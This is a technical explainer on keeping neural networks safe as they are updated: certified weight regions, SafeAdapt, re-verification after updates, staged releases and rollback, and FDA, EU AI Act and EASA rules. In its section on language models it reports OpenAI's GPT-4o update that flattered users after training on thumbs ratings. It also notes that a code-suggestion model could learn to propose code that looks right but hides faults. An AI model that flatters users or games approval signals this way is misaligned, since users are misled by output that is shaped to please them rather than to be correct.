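Another approach limits the weights. Before further training, engineers compute a region of weights in which every network meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy. Updates that stay inside this region don't need individual checks, whatever data or learning rule produced them.

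### A network with two weights

Take a single neuron with the output wx + b, where the input x lies between 0 and 2. The specification requires an output of at most 5. When w and b are both 1, the largest output is 3, at x = 2.

If each weight may change by up to α, the largest possible output is 2(1 + α) + (1 + α) = 3 + 3α. This reaches 5 when α is 2/3, so every network with both weights between 1/3 and 5/3 meets the specification. The allowed pairs of weights form a square, and in a larger network the allowed weights form a box with one dimension per weight.

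Suppose a training step would set w = 2.5 and b = 0. The largest output is 5, so this network also meets the specification, but its weights lie outside the box. Moving each weight to the nearest permitted value gives about (1.67, 0.33), which removes more than half of the increase in w.

A different box would not solve this, because any box that contains both (1, 1) and (2.5, 0) also contains (2.5, 1), which can produce an output of 6. A box lets each weight vary independently, so it can't allow a large w only when b is small. Regions with slanted sides can, but they take more computation.

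### Finding a large safe region

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) defines a *locally invariant domain* as a connected set of weights that includes the current ones and in which every network meets a specification, such as a minimum accuracy, on the data of an earlier task. The current weights alone would qualify but leave no room for learning, so the method searches for a large region.

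The search needs a fast way to bound the outputs of all networks in a box. *Interval bound propagation* replaces each weight with its permitted interval and calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. For example, multiplying a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 by an input between 2 and 3 gives a result between 1.8 and 3.3.

For a classifier, the worst case combines the lowest logit of the correct class with the highest logits of all the others. With two classes, if the correct class's logit is between 2 and 4 and the other class's is between 0 and 1.5, every network in the box classifies the example correctly. If the other class's logit could reach 3, the method counts the example as a possible error. The share of examples without a possible error is a guaranteed minimum accuracy for every network in the box.

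To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues work with the quantity

size of the box + λ(δ − worst-case error),

where δ is the permitted error and λ is the price of exceeding it. The search alternates between two steps:

1. It adjusts λ. If the worst-case error exceeds δ, λ rises. Otherwise λ falls, but never below zero.
2. It moves the edges of the box to increase the whole quantity. The box grows while λ is low and shrinks when λ is high, mainly along the weights that contribute most to the error.

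The search uses the probability assigned to the correct class rather than accuracy, because accuracy changes in jumps and gives it no direction to follow. A final calculation checks the true minimum accuracy.

Training on the new task proceeds as usual, except that after each step a *projection* returns any weight outside its interval to the nearest edge. Adaptive control uses projection in the same way, but here a calculation on the old task's data justifies the intervals.

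A larger box can be less useful. In the two-weight network, a box that lets w change by 0.5 and b by 1 is also safe, and its area is 2 instead of 1.78. But it moves the proposal (2.5, 0) to (1.5, 0), which is further than the smaller box moves it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also found that the boxes that allowed the best learning of a second task appeared early in their search, while later growth went mostly to weights with little effect on the output. They therefore save several boxes during the search and project onto the closest one, or onto the one with the lowest error on the current batch of data.

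After several tasks, the weights must stay in the intersection of all the regions. If one task allows a weight between 0.5 and 1.5 and the next allows 1.2 to 2.0, only 1.2 to 1.5 remains. Storing some old data avoids this shrinkage, because the method can then compute a new region around the current weights.

### From recorded examples to the whole task

A guarantee for the recorded examples does not automatically hold for other examples of the same task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a margin for sampling error. For accuracy on N independent examples, the margin is

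√(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. For β = 5 percent, this is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.2 points with 10,000. If every network in the box gets at least 94 percent of 1,000 examples right, the guaranteed accuracy on the task is therefore about 90 percent.

The margin is valid only if the examples were not used to train the network or choose the box. Otherwise, the search can select a box that happens to suit those examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe a held-out set for this purpose, but the algorithm they print uses the same data set for training and the search.

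### Results on images and text

Researchers usually test such methods on *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns a new task. A common remedy, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Training will still change those weights if doing so reduces the error on the new task by more than the penalty. *Learning without Forgetting* instead trains the network to keep reproducing its old outputs on the new data, but this doesn't guarantee that the network keeps its earlier abilities either.

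Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) developed InterContiNet, an earlier method with certified boxes, in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. They split ten classes of images into five tasks of two classes each. In the easiest setting, the network is given the task each image belongs to. In a harder setting, it isn't given the task, but all tasks share the same two output labels. In the hardest, it has to choose among all ten classes. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one.

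| Test | EWC | Learning without Forgetting | InterContiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, task known | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| Digits, two shared answers | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% |
| Digits, ten classes | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% |
| Photographs, task known | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% |
| Photographs, two shared answers | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| Photographs, ten classes | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% |

The certified boxes cost little accuracy compared with EWC, but Learning without Forgetting did much better on photographs when the task was known.

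The guaranteed accuracy can be far below the actual accuracy. In a test on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3 percent on its first task. When Wołczyk and colleagues required the box to preserve 95 percent of that accuracy, the guarantee was 90.5 percent. When they required only 5 percent, the guarantee fell below 5 percent, but the actual accuracy on the first task stayed above 90 percent throughout training.

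Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran similar tests with their own search. On digits, their method was competitive with the others in the hardest setting, while InterContiNet's intervals often collapsed and left little room to learn. Their method took 43 seconds to learn two tasks, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training.

Another of their experiments measured how much a network that had learned two digits could learn about two more while staying inside its region. With the plain search, its accuracy on the new digits was only 20 percent. Fixing the 5 percent of weights that mattered most for the old digits raised this to 39 percent, because the region could then be wider for the other weights. Accuracy was highest, at 73 percent, when the method used a few examples of the new digits to find the weights that would matter for them and fixed the other 82.5 percent. Fixing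 95 percent this way reduced accuracy to 7 percent or less. The results also varied widely between runs. The best method needs examples of the new task in advance, which an engineer may have for a planned update but won't have for an unforeseen failure.

For photographs, the method certified only the small classifier at the end of an 18-layer network, and the rest stayed fixed. The language-model tests were narrower still. Five models converted text into lists of numbers, and the method certified a single linear layer that used these numbers to recognise hate speech. That layer was trained on one collection of comments and then learned five others. Across the 25 combinations, staying inside the region sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new collection, and the method guaranteed a non-trivial minimum accuracy on the old one. In a similar test on sentiment in several languages, accuracies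 were close to EWC's. The language models never changed, so these results do not show that the method can protect a language model during fine-tuning.

### SafeAdapt and safe actions

Minimum average accuracy is a weak safety requirement for a controller, since a single wrong action can cause a crash. SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, instead requires a safe action in every dangerous state of the old task. It works in three steps:

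1. An engineer writes a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a failure state in the next step. The program lists every state with at least one unsafe action, together with the safe actions there.
2. The search described above finds a large box of weights in which the network's most probable action is safe in all the listed states.
3. The network learns the new task by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a projection onto the box after every update.

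The engineer doesn't need a full model of how the system moves. For an agent crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, it is enough to know that stepping towards an adjacent hole is unsafe.

The search again needs a smooth quantity, so Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability of all safe actions. A higher total does not always mean safer behaviour. For example, if two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, the safe total is 0.60 and the most probable action is safe. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the total rises to 0.61 but the most probable action is now unsafe.

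With M safe actions, this can't happen once their total exceeds M/(1 + M). The example has two safe actions, so the threshold is 2/3. If their total is above 2/3, one of them has more than 1/3, and the unsafe action has less than 1/3. SafeAdapt therefore requires the total to exceed this threshold for every network in the box.

The guarantee applies only when the agent always takes its most probable action. During training, the agent usually picks actions at random according to their probabilities, so it can still choose an unsafe action almost one time in three when the safe actions' probabilities add up to just above 2/3.

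Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The new task had holes in different places. The table compares SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with EWC.

| Grid and method | Old task: dangerous states with a safe action chosen | Old task: safe runs | New task: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
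| 4×4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| 4×4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8×8, unrestricted | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8×8, EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8×8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

On the 4×4 grid, EWC preserved a safe choice in 94 percent of the dangerous states, but only 60 percent of the runs were safe, because a single unsafe choice on the agent's path ends a run. SafeAdapt kept every run safe. It failed to learn the new task in some runs, but only on the largest grid.

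In another game, an agent collected apples and had to avoid poisoned ones. Unrestricted training and EWC each left unsafe choices in 7 percent of the dangerous states, but all their runs on the old task were safe because the agent never reached those states. SafeAdapt removed these unsafe choices too. The box preserves safe behaviour but not the ability to complete the old task, where SafeAdapt's reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, as it did with unrestricted training.

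Both games are tiny, and the guarantee requires a complete list of the dangerous states. The experiments also used only one penalty strength for EWC. A stronger penalty might have preserved more safe behaviour, but it still would not have provided a guarantee.

### How safe behaviour gets lost

Other experiments confirm that a network can forget safe behaviour just as it forgets other skills, but EWC can sometimes prevent this. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), a simulated robot switched from operating a faucet to pressing a button. Safety violations jumped when the robot learned with CPO, a method that limits violations during training on one task, but not when it learned with Safe EWC, a version of EWC for safe reinforcement learning. However, Safe EWC seemed to give up performance for safety.

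Language models can lose safe behaviour even when the new data are harmless. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on mathematics problems can break a model's safeguards, and argues that it isn't enough for the first updates to avoid the weights that matter for safety. A small example shows why. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both starting at 0, and is safe only while v stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The new task has the error

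(u − 1)² + (v − u²)².

At the start, the error falls only in the direction of u, so the first update doesn't change v. But once u has grown, the second term starts to increase v, and training ends at (1, 1), far outside the safe range. A projection that keeps v below 0.1 would prevent this.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that limiting weight updates alone cannot prevent shifts in a model's internal activations, so it recommends limiting both. This objection applies to limits based on an estimate of which weights matter. A certified box accounts for every activation its weights can produce, but only on the inputs used for the certificate.

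### Verifying the network again after each update

Engineers can instead leave training unrestricted and verify the network after each weight update. Wei and Liu (2021) did this in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* with a four-layer network that predicts human motion. Their verifier divides the input range into many parts and checks that the outputs for each part stay within limits. After an update, it reuses the old division, which avoids most of the computation.

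They also replaced each weight with a small interval, so the result remains valid until a weight leaves its interval. The intervals move with the network's weights instead of restricting its updates. With intervals five times as wide as the largest single update, the average check took 0.43 seconds instead of 11.6. At the F-15's 80 updates a second, about 35 updates would happen during one check, although the aircraft's networks were far smaller. The verifier also confirmed only 93 percent of the input range, about the same as without the shortcuts.

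The operating range can also grow, for example when a car meets lighting conditions outside its recorded data. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) reuse the bounds that an earlier proof established for each layer. If the new inputs still produce values within the old bounds at some layer, the old proof still applies from that layer onward.

In one example, the old proof assumes that a neuron never exceeds 12. When engineers widen the input range slightly, interval arithmetic gives a new limit of 12.4, which is too high to confirm the old proof. This limit is an overestimate because the neuron adds two values that can't both be large for the same input, and interval arithmetic ignores that. An exact calculation over just two layers of the network gives a maximum of 6.2, so the old proof still holds.

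Cheng and Yan tested the method on a small self-driving vehicle whose network chose the next point to steer towards. They verified only the layers after the image-processing ones. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) uses a verifier that splits a hard problem into cases, depending on whether particular neurons are active. When the network is updated, the verifier starts with the splits that worked for the original network. In a small example, this reduced the cases to analyse from nine to three.

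| Work | What changed | Time needed, compared with a full check |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and Liu | All weights | 4% |
| Wei and Liu | Last layer only | 1% |
| Wei and Liu | Input range | 8% |
| Cheng and Yan | Weights | 4% to 38% |
| Cheng and Yan | Input range | 0.2% to 5% |
| Ugare and colleagues | Weights of image classifiers | 42% on average |
| Ugare and colleagues | Weights of aircraft collision-avoidance networks | 26% on average |

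Such savings depend on the network. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied a related shortcut that reuses stored bounds for many checks of one network. Its benefit varied widely with the training method, and it sometimes slowed verification. Reuse worked poorly when the checks left different neurons undecided between active and inactive, because the stored bounds had to cover every case and became too loose to prove anything. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes another method for a fixed network, which stores combinations of conditions that earlier checks ruled out.

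Verification after each update allows more learning than a fixed box. In the two-weight example, it would accept (2.5, 0). But when a check fails, the system has already spent time on an update it can't use, and Wei and Liu leave repairing the network to future work. With a certified box, the slow calculation happens before training and each projection takes almost no time, which suits a controller that has to update its weights many times a second.

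### Why early layers freeze

Interval bounds become looser with every layer. Suppose each layer has 100 neurons with values near 1, connected by weights of magnitude about 0.1, and every weight may change by 0.001. The outputs of the first layer can then change by at most 0.1. The bound is about 1.1 for the second layer and about 11 for the third, because the method assumes that all 100 uncertain inputs to a neuron push it in the same direction. If only the third layer's weights may change, the bound on that layer's outputs is 0.1.

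A search for a large box therefore tends to give the last layers wide intervals and the early layers very narrow ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a sufficiently deep network can become effectively frozen. Such a network can still combine its existing features in new ways, but it can't learn to detect new features, which a camera network might need to do when it first encounters fog.

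The bounds are also pessimistic because they assume the worst weights for each example separately. One network in the box might misclassify one image, while another misclassifies a different one. The method counts both errors, although the deployed network has only one set of weights. More precise bounds exist, but they take longer to compute.

The intersection of many regions might also become too small for further learning. In a test by Wołczyk and colleagues, a network could still learn new classes at the end of a series of 20 tasks, but they note that a maliciously designed data set could leave no room for learning. Some common network parts, such as batch normalisation layers, also cause trouble. These layers depend on running averages of the data, and nobody can bound in advance how those averages will change.

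### Old specifications and new dangers

A certified region guarantees only what its specification states. If the specification covers photographs of roads in clear weather, the guarantee does not extend to the same roads in snow. A specification that requires an average accuracy of 90 percent also does not restrict which answers can be wrong, so an update within the region could correct harmless errors and introduce dangerous ones.

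SafeAdapt's rule for unsafe actions needs similar care, because it looks only one step ahead. The method assumes that every dangerous state has a safe action. This holds on a grid, where the agent can always step away from a hole, but a car travelling at 10 m/s half a metre from a wall has no safe action left. To use SafeAdapt on such a machine, an engineer would have to label every action that leaves the safe set as unsafe, which requires the model of motion that the method otherwise avoids. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield.

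A guarantee of safety on the old task also doesn't cover the new one. On Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt prevents the agent from choosing to step into the old holes, but the agent can still fall into new ones while it learns where they are. The region may not contain a network that can complete the new task safely, so engineers still need to test the network on that task before release.

The old specification may even rule out behavior that the aircraft needs under new conditions. Suppose engineers had certified that the F-15's networks would add almost no roll command when the pilot commands only pitch, which is correct for a healthy aircraft. If a stabilator then froze, every pitch command would need a roll correction, and the projection would block it. In Frozen Lake, the network avoids this conflict because it receives the task number as an input, so the agent can act differently on the same square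 in each task. An aircraft could use a failure signal in the same way, but it would first have to detect the failure.

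## Testing and approving updates to deployed systems

Engineers can test an update under new conditions by letting a copy of the network learn while the version in use stays fixed. The copy takes over only after a series of tests:

1. Engineers train the copy, or *candidate*, on recent data.
2. They test it on retained data that they have kept out of all training.
3. In *shadow testing*, the candidate receives the same live inputs as the version in use. The system records its outputs but doesn't act on them.
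4. In a *staged release*, the candidate takes over on a few machines first, then on more.
5. Engineers keep the old weights and restore them if the candidate performs badly, a step known as *rollback*.

The system still learns from use, but in steps that people can inspect.

### What each test can show

The retained data should cover both old and recent conditions, because a network can improve on new data while getting worse on old data. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, gives a hypothetical example of how to set a pass mark. Software in an intensive care unit warns staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, but the software's sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, may fall by no more than a set margin.

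Suppose the original sensitivity is 90 percent and the margin is 3 points, so the lower 95 percent confidence limit for a candidate's sensitivity must be above 87 percent. A candidate that detects 360 of 400 unstable patients passes because its limit is 87.5 percent. One that detects 90 of 100 fails because the smaller sample lowers the limit to 85.1 percent.

In the example, the margin applies to the original version. If each candidate only had to come within 3 points of the previous one, five updates that each lost 2 points could all pass, and sensitivity would fall from 90 to 80 percent. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one.

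Testing frequent updates on the same data also makes a passing result less reliable. Suppose a system proposes a new version every day for 20 days. If none is better than the present version and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias if they reuse test data.

Shadow testing works well for models that only make predictions. If a driving-time app runs two versions at once, the actual length of each trip shows which prediction was closer. Shadow testing gives weaker evidence about a controller, because the machine follows the old version's commands. A candidate that always steers slightly too far left would eventually drive the car off the road, but in a shadow test the old controller keeps bringing the car back to the middle. Engineers need a simulator to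 find out where the candidate would have taken the car.

A staged release limits the damage from a bad candidate update, but evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 devices in service, each used 20 times a day, and a candidate fails dangerously once in 2,000 uses. It would cause about 100 failures a day if installed on every device, and about one a day if installed on 1 percent of them. But the manufacturer needs about 30,000 uses without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a candidate fails less than once in 10,000 uses. That takes 15 days on 100 devices and less than four hours on all 10,000.

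Rollback helps only if the old version is still suitable. If engineers retrained the network because conditions had changed, restoring the old weights brings back the errors that prompted the retraining. Rollback also doesn't undo what the new version has already done, such as giving a patient too much insulin.

### Active and reserve weights

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design of this kind from a US Navy research centre. It was intended for a camera system for automatic tracking on aircraft carrier decks.

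The design combines several small image classifiers, each with two sets of weights. The *active* set keeps learning, while the *reserve* set stays fixed until the active set replaces it. A replacement has to meet three conditions:

- A human supervisor approves it, unless the operator has switched off this requirement.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The current weights fail those standards, or the operator has told the system to maximise performance and the new weights perform better.

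At the most cautious settings, a person has to approve every replacement, and a version that meets the standards stays in place even if a better one is available. The replacement overwrites the reserve weights, so rollback would also require a stored copy of the old ones, which Goodman and colleagues don't describe.

The system receives no correct answers during use, so it can't measure its accuracy on live images. It uses trust scores instead, including reconstruction error, distance to the nearest training example and measures of confidence. A monitor checks these scores against requirements and tests the system on a retained test set to detect forgetting. It can notify the users, start retraining or shut the system down.

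The system adds images it labels with high confidence to its own training data, so training on them can reinforce confident errors, as in test-time adaptation.

Goodman and colleagues tested parts of the design on small pictures of rotated digits. One classifier, trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees, correctly classified every image turned by 10 to 20 degrees but only 22 percent of those turned by 90 to 120 degrees. They then trained a set of classifiers on rotations of up to 20 degrees and tested them as the rotation increased. In the first test, the rotation increased by 10 degrees per time step, and retraining made no significant difference. In a second test, retraining and quickly replacing old data kept accuracy higher well beyond the original range. The monitor reported low confidence in the versions that replaced data slowly or didn't retrain at all.

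Goodman and colleagues conclude that the system can follow slow changes but not fast ones. But the rotation in the "slow" test increased by 5 to 20 degrees per step, which overlaps with the rate in the "fast" test, so speed alone may not explain the difference. Each result is also an average of only three runs.

They did not test the two parts that would support approval in advance: a predictor, which generates data the system is likely to encounter later, and a certifier, which estimates when the system will fail on such data. They planned to evaluate both in later work and to use images closer to those from carrier cameras.

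### How regulators set limits on change

A regulator can approve a plan that defines which changes the manufacturer may make and how to test them, in effect setting operating limits for updates. Frequent updates would be impractical if the regulator had to approve every new set of weights. The US and EU have adopted this approach for some products, but Europe's proposed aviation rules do not yet cover online learning.

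| | US medical devices | High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | European aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may change without a new review | Anything in the authorised plan, within the device's intended use | Changes that the provider defined before the first assessment | No provision for learning in operation |
| Evidence | Methods for data, retraining, testing and release, with pass marks set in advance | A description of the planned changes and of how the system will keep complying | Data quality, testing, robustness and monitoring of a fixed version |
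| What triggers a new review | A significant change that is outside the plan or departs from its methods | A "substantial modification" | Depends on rules for each area of aviation, which a second proposal is to adapt |
| Status in late 2026 | Non-binding guidance of August 2025, based on a law of December 2022 | In force since August 2024, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Guidance of March 2024 and draft rules of November 2025 |

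### Change plans for medical devices

The FDA's version is a *predetermined change control plan*, which a manufacturer submits with the device. It lists the planned changes, gives the method for making and testing each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three parts from the 2024 edition. The details below come from the 2024 edition.

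The FDA recommends that an update plan cover a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from additional camera models and adapting a device to a subgroup of its intended patients. If a candidate update fails its test and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update.

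An improvement can also fall outside the plan. In a second version of the intensive-care example, the manufacturer finds that the retrained software can predict instability before it begins. Advertising this ability requires a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August 2025 edition keeps the earlier two-part test. A change needs no new submission if the plan lists it and the manufacturer carries it out exactly as the plan describes. All changes must also follow the manufacturer's quality system. New rules for these systems, based on an international standard, took effect in February 2026. Changing the plan itself generally requires another review. A manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

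The guidance covers updates that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The FDA says it will consider plans for such updates but notes that these plans are more complex, and it suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised change plans through all three of its main approval routes, but this doesn't show how many of those plans allow automatic learning.

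A plan must also state whether every device will receive the same update or each hospital may have its own version. Local versions can suit local patients better, but they are harder to test. If 50 hospitals each use a device 600 times a day, a shared version is used 30,000 times in one day, while a version used at only one hospital needs 50 days to provide as much evidence.

The FDA asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria for rolling back to an earlier version and how it will respond to a rise in harmful events. The manufacturer sets the thresholds in its plan.

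### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be checked against the Act's requirements, in a conformity assessment, before it goes on the market. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial.

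Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a model underestimates the risk of sepsis in one group of patients, doctors may test fewer of them. Fewer cases then appear in the records, and a model trained on them learns to predict a low risk for that group.

These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028.

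Both the FDA's plans and the Act's exception cover only changes that someone foresaw. A manufacturer can plan to retrain a model every month on data from new patients, but it can't write a specific test for a disease that doctors haven't yet identified.

### European aviation

EASA (2026) describes proposed rules, published in November 2025, that apply the AI Act's requirements to aviation. The rules address the section of the Act containing Article 15 but not the one containing Article 43, so the Act's exception for planned changes doesn't automatically apply to aviation.

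EASA's proposal excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on 120magl, a website about drone rules. Both exclusions would probably apply to an adaptive controller like the F-15's. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA has yet to respond to them.

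In June 2026, EASA also released broader draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. Covering reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean allowing online learning, because engineers can train a network by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before flight.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reports the work of experts from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF. The group considered only networks that finish learning before they enter service, which it called a reasonable first step towards certification.

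EASA expects operators to monitor for worsening performance and changes in the data after release. This monitoring can show that a frozen network no longer suits its conditions, but fixing this requires a new version, which engineers have to assess before use.

### Language models updated from live use

Developers also train language models on users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that passed several tests but had to be withdrawn. The training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After its release on April 25, 2025, the updated model flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged their anger or doubts.

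Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on stored questions and with a small share of users, and both results looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. It began rolling the update back on April 28, which took about a day.

A user trial was unlikely to catch this fault. Users had rewarded flattering answers during training, so they would probably like them in the trial too. The trial and the training relied on nearly the same signal, which could look good despite the fault, much as a controller's tracking error can stay small while its weights drift. OpenAI responded by treating behaviour problems as grounds to block a release, even if the measured results are good.

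Cursor, the maker of a code editor, describes a much faster cycle in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Its model suggests code as programmers type and learns from whether they accept it. In the post's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and staying silent earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

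so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25 percent.

The learning method needs data from the version it is improving, so Cursor has to release new versions to users quickly. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher.

Live users can test updates to a code-suggestion model because programmers see each suggestion before accepting it, and a bad one usually wastes only a moment of their attention. Accepted code can still be wrong, though, and a model could learn to suggest code that looks right but contains a subtle fault.

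### Frozen versions and fast faults

A frozen network is easier to assess than one that keeps learning, because every test and every hour of use adds evidence about the same network. If it fails, engineers can run the same weights again to find the cause. With a network that has updated itself thousands of times, they first have to recover the weights it had when it failed.

But conditions can change while a network is frozen, so delaying an update can also cause harm. Suppose the present version in the fleet of 10,000 devices has begun to fail once in 5,000 uses, or 40 times a day, and a candidate would fail only twice a day. Limiting the candidate to 1 percent of the devices for 15 days allows about 560 failures that an immediate release would have prevented. If the candidate turned out to be worse, the same delay would prevent many failures. How long a stage should last therefore depends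 on how dangerous the present version has become and how much the engineers trust the new one.

Staged releases are too slow for faults that develop in seconds. A damaged aircraft, for example, may have to adapt before there is time for a shadow test or a human decision.

Engineers can instead prepare several versions in advance and switch between them. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes such a design for an uncrewed aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. In the simulator, one of two trained networks had a small bias on one side of the line. The other did better there but made large errors far from the line on the opposite side.

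A program runs simulated taxi tests of about three minutes each, choosing the next test to reveal as much as possible about the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The results show which of the two networks works better in which conditions, and engineers turn them into rules for a runtime monitor. If the network in use no longer meets its requirements, the monitor switches to the other network, or to a verified fallback if neither is good enough. The design also allows a gradual handover and prevents rapid switching.

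Because both networks stay fixed, the aircraft can respond quickly without using untested weights. But the monitor can choose well only in conditions the simulations covered.
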